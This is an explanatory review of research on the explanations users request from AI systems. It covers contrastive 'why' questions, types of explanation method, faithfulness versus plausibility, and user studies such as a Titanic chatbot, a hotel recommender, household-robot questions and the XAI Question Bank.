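# What users ask for when they request explanations from AI systems

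## What happens when someone asks an AI system to explain itself?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of its work concerns programs that sort or score things, such as loan applications or abusive messages. The field now also covers chatbots, since users can ask them to explain an answer. An *explanation request* is any question or demand in which a user seeks information about an AI system or its output. Examples include a loan applicant typing "why was I refused?" and a student asking a chatbot how it arrived at a date.

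The user starts with an *information need*, something they want to find out, and puts it into words. The system selects an *operation*, one of the things it can compute about the model, runs it, and words the result as a reply. The user then forms a belief from the reply. A mismatch can arise at each of these stages, and the user may end up with a belief that is false, or true but irrelevant to what they wanted to find out.

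### Basic terms and an example

A *model*, in this field, is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into an output. Developers usually fit it to past data instead of writing its rules by hand. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a *feature* as an input variable to a machine learning model. Income can be a feature, and so can a word in a text. The output is called a *prediction* even when it isn't about the future, as with the label "spam" on an email. With a chatbot, the output is the model's response to the user's prompt.

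An explanation can be *local*, covering one prediction, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour in general. "Why was I refused?" calls for a local explanation, while "What does the bank look at?" calls for a global one. The difference matters because a local explanation may hold for one applicant and fail for the next.

A very small credit model will serve as the running example. It has two features and computes a score as follows:

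score = 50 + 5 × (income − 4) − 4 × |accounts − 3|

Income is in tens of thousands, and "accounts" is the number of credit accounts the applicant holds. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, so one account and five accounts are both two away from three. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 40. The applicant has an income of 3 (30,000) and 6 accounts, so the score is 50 − 5 − 12 = 33 and the bank refuses.

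No real applicant sees a formula like this, and for most models in use a formula would not help. For the experiments in *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a credit model on only six features, but it was a neural network, and a lay person cannot read its weights as reasons. Larger networks may perform millions of multiplications per prediction. The advantage of the two-feature model is that anyone can check an explanation of it against the arithmetic.

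Here are four things the refused applicant might ask:

- Which factors mattered most to my score?
- Did my number of accounts count for me or against me?
- If my number of accounts rose and nothing else changed, would my score go up or down?
- What should I change to get approved?

Xuan and colleagues asked people without training in machine learning these kinds of questions, which they called questions of ranking, effect, direction and action. The four are easy to conflate in conversation. Someone who types "why was I refused?" may be asking any of them, or several at once.

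### What "why" asks for

The idea that an explanation is an answer to a question comes from philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought it to computer scientists in a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. On this view, people can't judge whether an explanation is good until they know which question it answers. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, applied this idea by describing what users need from explanations as a list of questions they might ask.

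Most authors Miller reviews hold that "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the *fact*) and Q is something that did not happen (the *foil*). Speakers often leave out the foil, which makes the question ambiguous. In Miller's example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open it for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

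The philosopher Peter Lipton, quoted in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), made the requirement more exact by arguing that an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a causal difference, meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q failed to occur. This makes some answers much shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. A full account of why the animal is a beetle would also have to cover the other features.

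The refused applicant could have several foils in mind. The simplest is approval, as in "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" Or a colleague may have been approved, and the applicant wants to know why their results differed. If both earn 30,000, income cannot be part of that answer, even though it was used to calculate both scores. Or the bank may have approved the same applicant last year, in which case the answer must be something that has changed since then, in the applicant's circumstances or in the model. A system that has only today's application and today's model cannot answer the question about the colleague or the one about last year.

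Lipton found that taking the foil to be "not P" amounts to asking for every cause of P, which is rarely what anyone wants. So always using "not P" is a poor way to avoid guessing the foil.

Not everyone accepts that a "why?" question always has a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber recognise "plain fact" questions, which people ask out of curiosity about how something fits into the world and which call for an unbroken causal story. They agree that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanations are inevitably contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could account for them even if they were. These objections leave room for the weaker claim that "why?" *usually* carries an unstated contrast. That claim fits a borrower who expected a yes better than it fits an auditor, who may want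 to know everything that went into the 33. A short contrastive answer would leave most of that out.

"Why?" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from Daniel Dennett. An applicant who asks why the number of accounts matters at all may want to know how it affects the score, or what the bank hoped to achieve by including it. A system cannot determine the bank's purpose from the formula.

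### The kinds of explanation on offer

These varied questions get only a few kinds of answers. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction, and SHAP is the best-known method for producing one. Interfaces often show the numbers as bars or, for text inputs, highlight the words with the highest numbers. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that would have received a different output. For someone refused a loan, it describes a slightly different applicant whom the model would have approved.

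A *what-if curve* plots how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. Its technical names are ICE curve and ceteris paribus ("other things equal") profile. An explanation by *similar examples* presents cases that resemble the user's and received the same output. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes a program whose predictions can be explained completely this way. The program labels an image by finding the most similar images and taking their most common label.

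A *self-explanation* is a language model's own verbal account of why it gave an answer. It requires no separate explanation method because the model generates the account as text when the user asks for it.

These forms are not interchangeable. *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter of the same textbook, notes that attributions do not show how sensitive the prediction is to changes in a feature, and recommends what-if curves to show this.

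### From the need to the belief

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes explanation as a sequence in which the system acts first and the user second. In this account, an explanation succeeds only if the model predicts accurately, the explanation is true to the model and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands it properly. The accuracy of the prediction is separate from the other conditions, because even a flawless explanation of the score of 33 doesn't show whether people with that score really fail to repay.

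People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them. Surprise has many sources, and an explanation of the model may not address the relevant one. The refused applicant, for example, may suspect that the bank has the wrong number of accounts on file. An explanation of how the model treats six accounts will not settle whether six is correct.

The user then has to put the question into words, and the literal wording may not show what they want to know. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) imagine a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake, finds that the cake does not fit in the fridge, and leaves it on the cool patio. Its owner asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?" The literal answer is that the cake must stay cool, but the owner already knows that and wants to know why the cake is not in the fridge. Users can also express the same need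 in quite different sentences. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) give the examples "what are the most important features for this prediction" and "what inputs did the model rely on when making this classification", both of which call for a feature attribution.

The system must next decide what to compute. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dialogue system in which a language model translates the typed question into a formal command from a fixed set. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that this extra layer can misread the question or run the wrong explanation. If the applicant's "why was I refused?" was a request for advice and the system runs an attribution, every later step answers a different question. A chatbot that explains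 its own answer usually skips this stage and replies directly, without a separate computation that anyone could inspect.

Even a computed explanation may misdescribe the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose the bank's system replied that it had rejected the application because of a late payment in March. The applicant might well believe it, but the example model has no feature for late payments, so the explanation would be plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, suggest that this combination may be the worst case when there are legal consequences at stake. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

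Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by examining it more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and do well, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models' self-explanations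 has put too much weight on plausibility.

Any explanation simplifies, so it can only be faithful to a degree, and users would like to know how faithful it is. Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who use explanation tools in their work, and 24 disliked having no way to tell how accurate an explanation was.

The system must also put the result into words. In a sample conversation from Slack and colleagues, a user asks how important body mass index is to a diabetes model's predictions for patients over thirty. The computation yields an average rank of 2.86 among eight features, where 1 is the most important. The reply gives this figure and adds that body mass index is "highly important". That describes the rank fairly, but a patient could easily take it to mean that losing weight would greatly change the prediction, which the rank does not establish.

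In the last stage, which the system controls least, the user draws conclusions from the explanation. Every explanation has a *scope*, the set of conclusions it supports, and people can draw conclusions outside it without noticing. One participant in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues looked at a feature attribution in which three features had counted against an applicant. The participant reasoned that the values of those features must be low and that the applicant should raise them. The attribution does not support this advice, because a feature can also count against someone by being too high. Users can draw such *out-of-scope conclusions* even when the system has interpreted the request correctly, computed the explanation correctly and answered in clear language.

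## What do people ask when they can ask anything?

Developers built many explanation methods without first finding out what users wanted explained. Kuźba and Biecek (2020) made this complaint in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?* and built a chatbot that accepted any question about a model, including questions it could not answer. Other researchers have collected questions about hotel recommendations, household robots, a bird-identification app and mock-ups of tools for doctors and teachers. The questions depended partly on what the system could do, who took part and what the researchers told participants.

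The same mismatch had already appeared in context-aware applications, programs that react to circumstances such as the user's location. Early explanation tools for these programs answered only a few types of question: what, why, why not, and which input values the program had used. Users asked for more, and researchers later built a toolkit that generated answers to eight types of question.

### A chatbot about the Titanic

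Kuźba and Biecek's model predicted whether a passenger on the Titanic would have survived, from details such as age, gender, ticket class and fare. It was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees and gives no readable reason for a prediction. Users described themselves as passengers, or played one of two ready-made characters, and a chatbot told them their chance of survival. The chatbot could also draw a what-if curve or a chart of each feature's contribution. These gave users a starting point, but Kuźba and Biecek mainly wanted to see what else they would ask.

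The researchers shared the chatbot mostly with data scientists and users of R, a programming language for statistics, and analysed two weeks of conversations. They dropped irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three queries, which left 621 conversations containing 5,675 queries. They then sorted the queries into types by hand and counted how many conversations included each type.

| Type of query | Typical content | Dialogues (of 621) |
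|---|---|---|
| Why | "why is my chance so low?" | 73 |
| What-if | "what if I'm older?" | 72 |
| What the system knows about the user | "what do you know about me" | 57 |
| The data | "how many women survived" | 54 |
| Feature importance | "Does gender influence the survival chance?" | 31 |
| How to improve | "what should I do to survive" | 24 |
| Comparison of groups | "which class has the highest survival chance" | 22 |
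| Who has the best score | "who is most likely to survive" | 20 |
| The model itself | its algorithm, code or accuracy | 14 |
| Contrastive | why two passengers received different predictions | 1 |
| Interaction with a plot | follow-up questions about a chart on the screen | 0 |
| Similar cases | "what about people similar to me" | 0 |

The counts add up to 368, so at least 253 dialogues, or two in five, contained none of these queries. Even among people with a professional interest in models, a large share never asked the explanation chatbot to explain anything. They presumably entered passenger details and read predictions, which the chatbot also handled.

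The count of 57 for "what do you know about me" is probably too high, because a button suggested that query, the only one users did not have to think of themselves. Some users may also have seen a demonstration of the chatbot, which Kuźba and Biecek name as a possible source of bias. The chatbot had charts ready for the two most common types of query, which may help explain why they were the most common.

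Other counts are too low. Only one dialogue contained an explicitly contrastive query, but this category covered only questions about why two passengers received different predictions. "Why is my chance so low?" also implies a comparison, though it doesn't specify with what, so the low count is weak evidence against the view that "why?" usually carries an unstated contrast. Users more often followed up one prediction with something like "what about Jack" than asked a contrastive question outright. Some also answered their own what-if questions, without typing them, by repeatedly changing the passenger's details and asking for a new prediction.

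Users also asked about features the model did not have, including nationality, race and income. The reply "The model does not use income" would be true, but it could mislead users into thinking that wealth made no difference to the prediction. Income is closely correlated with ticket class and fare, which the model did use.

### Choosing a hotel

Unlike the Titanic users, the 20 participants in *Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) had a decision to make. They had to plan an imaginary holiday, and they saw six recommended hotels and typed questions into a chat box. A researcher wrote the replies, but participants were meant to think they came from a machine (a Wizard of Oz study).

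The participants asked 81 questions. The largest group, 29 questions, were requests for a simple fact about one hotel, such as "Does Hotel Julian have a pool?" Another 14 were about the reason for a recommendation, such as "Why is Hotel Julian my top recommendation?" Nobody asked a what-if question or asked how accurate the recommendations were. One person asked how the price of the hotel had been decided, which a recommender cannot explain because it does not set prices.

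In *ConvEx-DS*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler then replaced the hidden researcher with a working program and collected 1,806 questions from 298 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants had to ask at least five questions to be paid and asked six on average, so the number probably reflects the quota more than their curiosity. In the instructions, the researchers said they were mainly interested in questions about why the system had recommended these hotels.

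Despite this, only 24 of the 1,806 questions concerned the algorithm, its inputs or the system's functions. That count excludes "why is this hotel recommended?", which the researchers classed as a question about hotels. People wanted reasons based on locations, prices and guests' opinions, and showed almost no interest in how the program produced its ranking.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler had seen the same pattern in the smaller study and offered several explanations. The recommendations looked sensible, so people had no reason to be suspicious. A poor hotel also does less harm than a wrong diagnosis or a refused loan. And since guests can only fully judge a hotel by staying there, they may care more about other guests' opinions than about how a program works. The researchers did not test these explanations against each other, which would take something like a version of the study with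 some plainly odd recommendations.

### Questions for a robot

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected questions without having a system answer them. They recruited 100 people online, who each watched several videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The 15 videos came from public demonstrations and averaged 35 seconds. The seven reports included a few failures, such as a broken plate. Participants wrote down the questions they would want the robot to be able to answer. The researchers kept 1,893 questions and sorted them into 12 categories.

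| Category | Example from the dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | 21.4% |
| Abilities | "Can you do that faster?" | 12.6% |
| Assessment of the task or of itself | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | 10.7% |
| Why | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 9.8% |
| State of the environment | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | 8.1% |
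| Time | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew | "How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes?" | 6.4% |
| Mental state | "Did you enjoy the task?" | 6.2% |
| Potential issues | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 6.1% |
| How the robot decided | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | 5.4% |
| Future actions | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | 4.3% |
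| Technical details | "How do you see the objects around you?" | 2.7% |

The prompts shaped these shares. The first asked for questions about the robot's behaviour in the task "in response to which the robot has to explain itself", and ruled out general questions, such as one about the weather. The second asked what else such a robot should be able to answer, beyond what the participant had just seen. This probably helped to put abilities in second place, since "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" is a natural response. Only about one question in ten was a why-question, which seems surprisingly low given that the first prompt asked for questions that call for an explanation.

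People's questions also depended on the format. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports and 16% of those about videos. A report that the robot "cleaned the dishes" leaves out most of what happened, while a video shows it. Someone who comes home to a finished job may therefore ask different questions from someone who watched it being done.

Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Wachowiak and colleagues adjusted the averages for differences between participants and between scenarios. Questions about potential issues had the highest average, at 4.01. Why-questions ranked second to last at 3.58, well below questions about how the robot knew something and just above questions about the robot's mental state, at 3.53. All 12 categories averaged at least 3.5, so even the lowest-rated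 questions mattered to the people who asked them.

This rating is poor evidence that people care little about reasons, because most of the scenarios showed a robot succeeding at an ordinary chore. Only 26 of the 190 why-questions asked why the robot had failed or been unable to do something. "Why did you bump into the bed?" is a less idle question than "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?", so a study with more accidents might well have produced a higher rating.

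Sorting the questions involved some guesswork about what people meant. For example, "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the forks. A second annotator recoded 96 of the questions and agreed with the first on 79%. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that future participants also write an answer they would find satisfying, which would show what information they wanted.

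### What prompts a request

Spillner and colleagues argue that when people generally trust a system, they mostly ask for an explanation because it did something they did not expect. The argument is conceptual, and they collected no questions to test it. They add that surprise does not necessarily mean the system made an error. The user and the system may have different facts, and either side's may be out of date, or they may follow different rules, such as whether guests should take off their shoes.

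In the loan example, an applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may be disputing either a fact or a rule. They may suspect that the bank has the wrong number of accounts on file, or they may think that having six accounts should not count against anybody.

In the hotel collection, one participant asked why a hotel with 17 reviews and positive feedback scored lower than hotels with fewer reviews. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler list this among 16 questions that hardly fitted their categories. Yet the theory of contrastive explanation would predict such a question, because the participant was comparing hotels explicitly and was surprised by the score. In earlier work, Wachowiak and colleagues had catalogued the situations in which people demand an explanation from a robot, including errors, uncertainty and behaviour that was merely not the best available.

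People also ask because they have a decision to make, even when nothing has gone wrong. Someone choosing a hotel, for example, may want to know which one has a gym. In a medical setting, both triggers can occur together. A doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program asks for an explanation to help decide whose judgement is more likely to be right.

Curiosity only weakly prompts people to ask for explanations. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They also surveyed these users with questions based on the XAI Question Bank, a list of user questions by Liao and colleagues. For every question on the list, most or all participants said they knew the answer or were curious to know more.

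The interviewers then asked how much effort the participants would make to find out. One said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", and nine others felt much the same. Another participant said they would never have thought, unprompted, to ask why the app had given a particular answer or what would have changed it. Surveys that ask people to tick questions on a list will therefore overstate demand for explanations.

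When discussing how they used the app, the same people made specific requests. Eight wanted to see the app's confidence in an identification. Others wanted to know its limits, or wanted it to mark which part of a recording contained the species it had named, because several birds often sing at once. They made these requests before the researchers had shown them any explanations. All the information they requested would help users decide whether to believe the app each time they used it.

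### Novices and experts

Wachowiak and colleagues compared the questions of 76 participants who rated their experience with robots at 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale with those of 24 who rated it at 4 to 7. Novices devoted 23.3% of their questions to execution details and 9.8% to the state of the environment, compared with 15.7% and 3.1% for the experienced group. The experienced group asked relatively more about potential issues and about how the robot made decisions. Perhaps people who know a little about robots already expect things to go wrong and want to know how. However, the experienced group is small, and "experienced" is a loose label, since only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

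Participants with a more positive attitude to robots tended to rate their questions as more important, with a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with experience was weaker, at 0.19, and could have been due to chance.

The bird-app study distinguished expertise in AI from expertise in birds. Five of the 20 participants used, studied or worked with AI every day, and three of these were curious enough that they would contact the developers or experiment with the data themselves. Three keen birders with a moderate knowledge of AI were also unusually curious, and wanted to know how the app handled difficult cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. Their interest in birds seems to have made them curious about the app, as technical knowledge did for the others.

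People with technical knowledge don't always ask technical questions, either. The Titanic chatbot had an audience of data scientists, who could have asked about its algorithm or accuracy, but only 14 dialogues contained such a question. Perhaps they saw little reason to check the quality of a model about a shipwreck from 1912.

### What people want to do with the answer

People may want an explanation for reasons their request doesn't state. Kim and colleagues showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for the bird app and asked what they would use them for. Fourteen of the 20 wanted to get better at identifying birds themselves. Seven said they would use the explanations to decide when to trust the app, the purpose researchers cite most often. Four hoped to learn how to take better photos or recordings for the app.

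Much of what that last group saw didn't help them. One participant asked of a heatmap, an image that highlights the regions that mattered to the output, "Does it make you take a different photo?" The participant wanted to know what to do differently, like someone who asks "what should I change to get approved?" Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model and could only show invented explanations, so participants were describing how they intended to use explanations, and nobody knows whether real ones would have served those purposes.

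Users may not want to learn from other AI systems. Few people, for example, would want a face recognition program to teach them to recognise faces. Kim and colleagues suspect that users wanted to learn from the bird app because it is better at identifying birds than most of them are.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) set out to connect each piece of information with what people would do with it. They interviewed nine doctors, who imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and five computer science teachers, who imagined using one that places students in courses. Each participant worked through a mock interface, thinking aloud about what they would do. From the transcripts, the researchers catalogued 12 categories of information and 60 actions.

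Some of the information participants wanted was about the model, such as how a patient's age or glucose level affected the recommendation. Knowing this helped them see their options and compare the output with what they already knew. They also wanted to know how other inputs would change the result, so that they could anticipate outcomes or change a decision. Performance figures helped them judge the model but did not always help them act. One teacher, told that the accuracy was 95%, asked what would happen to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake.

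Many of the questions in the catalogue have little to do with the model's computation. Participants asked who had built the system and with what qualifications, what colleagues thought of its advice, and what the consequences would be for patients or students. A doctor said it would matter whether a pain specialist or a third-year resident had rejected the recommended drug. Participants also wanted a way to report problems and to know how quickly somebody would reply; one doctor would wait 20 minutes for an answer to a medical question.

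Participants most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as research databases, clinical guidelines and teaching standards. The mock interface included a search bar for this kind of material, which must have encouraged them. But they wanted the references so they could check the output against something outside the system, which no account of the model's reasoning can provide.

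Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mentions of what they call mental-state actions, such as understanding something, comparing options or coming to trust the system. They counted 200 mentions of direct interactions with the system and 270 of actions in the outside world, such as phoning a pharmacist. When asked what the information would lead to, one doctor said it would increase trust and added, "I know that's not an active verb." The researchers can defend counting mental changes as actions, because people usually change their minds before they change what they do. But almost any explanation will make somebody feel that they understand more, so an explanation judged by that feeling can count as a success while leaving the user with a false belief.

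### Typed questions and imagined ones

In all three collections, people rarely asked about the system itself. Questions about the model came up in 2% of the Titanic dialogues, technical details made up 2.7% of the robot questions, and system-related questions were barely 1% of those about hotels. This is the most dependable result because the three groups of participants had little in common. People asked far more often about facts, such as what the robot did, how many women survived, or whether a hotel had a pool.

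Questions that state an explicit contrast are a minority everywhere. Among the robot questions, 28% of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" The rest left the listener to infer it. A system therefore usually can't rely on users to state the contrast.

People also run their own experiments, whether or not they ask what-if questions, and counts of typed questions don't include these experiments. Two users of the bird app had clipped recordings or removed the location to see what changed, and others had tested it by impersonating birds. The Titanic users were also experimenting when they re-entered their details.

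The demand for what-if answers varies much more with the setting. What-if questions were among the most common in the Titanic chatbot study and absent from the small hotel study. The Titanic model made predictions about the users themselves, so they could vary their own details, whereas the hotel guests could look at another hotel instead. The robot dataset contains 77 questions labelled "what-if", but they are about how the robot would cope with a dropped shirt or another mishap, which a what-if curve would not answer. Designers who add up the what-if questions from different studies would therefore be combining different needs.

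Interest in performance also varies. None of the 20 hotel guests asked how reliable the recommendations were, while the system's confidence was among the things bird-watchers asked about most. A bird identification is either right or wrong, but it is less clear what would make a hotel recommendation wrong.

Some differences come from how the questions were collected. Typing a question into a working system takes effort and brings a reply, which affects what the person asks next. Many Titanic users never asked for an explanation, whereas people paid to write questions had to write some. Questions typed into the hotel system averaged 7.4 words, and those written for the robots averaged 9.7. Imagined questions cover more situations, including accidents that no participant has experienced, but they record what people think a machine should be able to answer. After living with the robot for a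 month, a person might stop asking what it can do and start asking why it did something differently that day.

The typed questions have a different weakness, because people adapt what they ask to the program they are using. The Titanic chatbot sorted every message into one of 40 types. Later versions of the hotel system answered about 81% of questions, and users complained that some answers lacked detail. Both systems were much simpler than today's chatbots, which will attempt a reply to almost anything. Nobody asked a follow-up question about a chart in 2020, but that is weak evidence about what people would ask now.

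A fluent reply can also hide that the system lacks the information. To answer "What temperature did you cook the food at?", a robot needs only a record of the temperature, not an explanation method. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to such records may make up an answer. They recommend that designers use people's questions to decide what a robot should log.

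## Which of these questions do explanation methods cover?

The best-known list connecting users' questions with explanation methods is the *XAI Question Bank* (XAI is short for explainable AI), which Liao and colleagues published in 2020. The chatbot, hotel and robot studies started from what users asked, but Liao and colleagues first wrote down the questions that existing methods could answer. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM to find out what else users asked.

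### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues used surveys of the field to list the forms of explanation a user might see. They ignored differences that matter mainly to data scientists, such as which models a method works on. They took four types of question from earlier research on context-aware applications: how, why, why not and what if. When they matched these to existing methods, they found that the methods could answer two more types, which they named "how to be that" and "how to still be this". They wanted their question bank to include anything that makes a model easier to understand, so they added questions about input, output and performance.

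| Type | What the user wants to know | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data the model learned from | "Whose past loans did the model learn from?" |
| Output | What the output means and how to use it | "What does a score of 33 mean?" |
| Performance | How accurate or reliable the model is | "How often does it refuse people who would have repaid?" |
| How | How the model works in general | "What does the bank look at?" |
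| Why | What led to this output | "Why did I score 33?" |
| Why not | Why the model did not give some other output | "Why didn't I get a yes?" |
| What if | What the output would be for a changed case | "What would I score with five accounts?" |
| How to be that | What change, usually the smallest, would give a different output | "What would get me approved?" |
| How to still be this | What change, usually the largest, would leave the output the same | "How much more could I earn and still get a no?" |

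"Input" here means the training data, not the applicant's details. "How to still be this" is probably the least familiar type. The example model refuses anyone with six accounts who earns less than 44,000, so the applicant would still be refused if their income rose from 30,000 to 40,000.

Liao and colleagues then matched nine kinds of method to these types.

| Method | What it shows | Question types it can answer, at least in some cases |
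|---|---|---|
| Global feature importance | How much weight each feature has in the model overall | How |
| Decision tree approximation | A simple tree that imitates the model | How, why, why not, what if |
| Rule extraction | If-then rules that imitate the model | How, why, why not, what if |
| Feature attribution | Each feature's share in one prediction | Why |
| Local rules or trees | A rule that this case meets and that guarantees its output | Why, how to still be this |
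| What-if curves and similar methods | How the prediction changes as a feature changes | What if, how to be that, how to still be this |
| Contrastive or counterfactual features | Features that would alter the prediction if changed, added or removed | Why, why not, how to be that |
| Similar examples | Typical cases with the same output | Why, how to still be this |
| Counterfactual example | A slightly different case with another output | Why, why not, how to be that |

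Some of these matches are only partial. Liao and colleagues separate the questions a method mainly addresses from those it can answer only some of the time. For example, a decision tree that imitates a model mainly answers "how" questions. It can often answer "why", "why not" and "what if" questions too, but it may not match the model for a particular applicant.

"Why" appears in seven of the nine rows, so a system that recognises a why-question still has seven kinds of answer to choose from. None of the rows includes input, output or performance.

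### What the designers reported

The practitioners worked on products such as decision support for doctors, supply-chain tools and a customer-service chatbot. In about 1,000 minutes of interviews, they mentioned 170 questions that users asked or might ask, and 124 of these (73%) fell under one of the nine types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product, such as a request for an article's summary. They used the remaining 24 to add a category called "others" to the bank, with five new forms of question: how the system will change over time, how to improve it, why the developers used a certain feature, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had.

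The 73% figure overstates what explanation methods can do because it includes questions about input, output and performance. The questions are also second-hand, since Liao and colleagues spoke to designers, not users.

The designers' main complaint was that the methods did not answer "why not" questions. Some worked on tools that highlight the keywords behind a prediction, but when the prediction was wrong, the highlights did not explain why the model had missed the right answer. Another had tried LIME, a feature attribution method, on a tool for managing sales stock. Its explanation was that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, and the designer wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" Liao and colleagues point out that the model often has no record of the outcome the user expected, and suggest letting the user specify it.

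Research at the time did little to fill this gap. Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, sorted 218 papers on explaining language-processing models by form of explanation and matched the forms to the question bank. They estimate that about 75% of the work used forms that can answer "why is this instance given this prediction?" and under 1% used forms that can answer "why is the instance predicted P instead of Q?" Only three papers focused on counterfactual explanations, though the survey ends in 2020 and Shen and Huang note that more such work was already appearing. Their percentages measure how much researchers worked on a form of explanation, not how well it answers the question.

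The designers said the available answers to other types of question were of little practical use. Users asked what to do with an output more often than what it was. Lay people found accuracy figures hard to interpret, and users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for their own task. Designers also struggled to decide how much detail to give when users asked how a system worked. Many users only wanted to know the most important features, and one designer could not imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about an algorithm.

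The designers mentioned only three questions about alternative scenarios, across the types "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this", whereas 72 of the Titanic dialogues contained a what-if query. Few commercial products offered explanations that answer such questions, and Liao and colleagues suspect that people would ask for them more if they knew about them. Companies also withheld some answers to protect their data or because they feared legal trouble if they revealed how an algorithm worked, and a better explanation method would not change that.

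### Designing from the questions

The designers wanted guidance on which explanations to offer. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, responded with a procedure in four steps:

1. Designers ask users what the system would have to answer to be useful and trustworthy, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like.
2. They group the questions by type and decide which types matter most.
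3. Together with engineers, they match those types to methods.
4. They build a design, test it against what users said they needed, and revise it.

A guide for the third step lists methods available as free software for most types of question. For questions about performance, data and output, it mostly lists measurements and documents. These include *datasheets*, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains, and *model cards*, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limits.

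The team tried the procedure on a system for predicting which hospital patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. One participant asked what had been done for patients with the same risk profile who had fared well. Liao and colleagues classed this as a "how to be that" question, for which their guide suggests counterfactual methods. A counterfactual would describe a change in the patient's data that lowers the predicted risk. It would not show how other patients had been treated, which is a matter for medical records. The method suggested for a type of question therefore does not always answer a question of that type.

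### Art historians and an image search tool

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the bank on people while they were using an AI system. They gave 12 art historians a tool that searches museum collections for similar images and lets users choose how it represents images and measures similarity. Each participant spent about 25 minutes on a search from their own research, thinking aloud in German. The researchers did not encourage participants to talk about explanations, so the recorded needs came up during the work.

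Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's questions. Where a participant wanted to know something that was not in the bank, they drafted a new question, and they kept it only if it could apply to other AI systems as well. This produced 11 additions:

- **The interface:** what the system lets the user do, and what a particular control does.
- **Settings:** how a setting affects the system, and what the system would predict with a different setting.
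- **Results:** where a result comes from, what range the results cover, how many there can be, and why the system shows certain results before the user has done anything.
- **Change:** how updates have affected the system, and whether it learns from this user's interaction.
- **Responsibility:** who made the system and who is responsible for it.

Participants often asked who had made the tool, and Sipos and colleagues link this question to how reliable participants thought the tool was. Among the added questions, only those about settings resemble the what-if questions an explanation method handles, and users can answer them by changing the setting and searching again.

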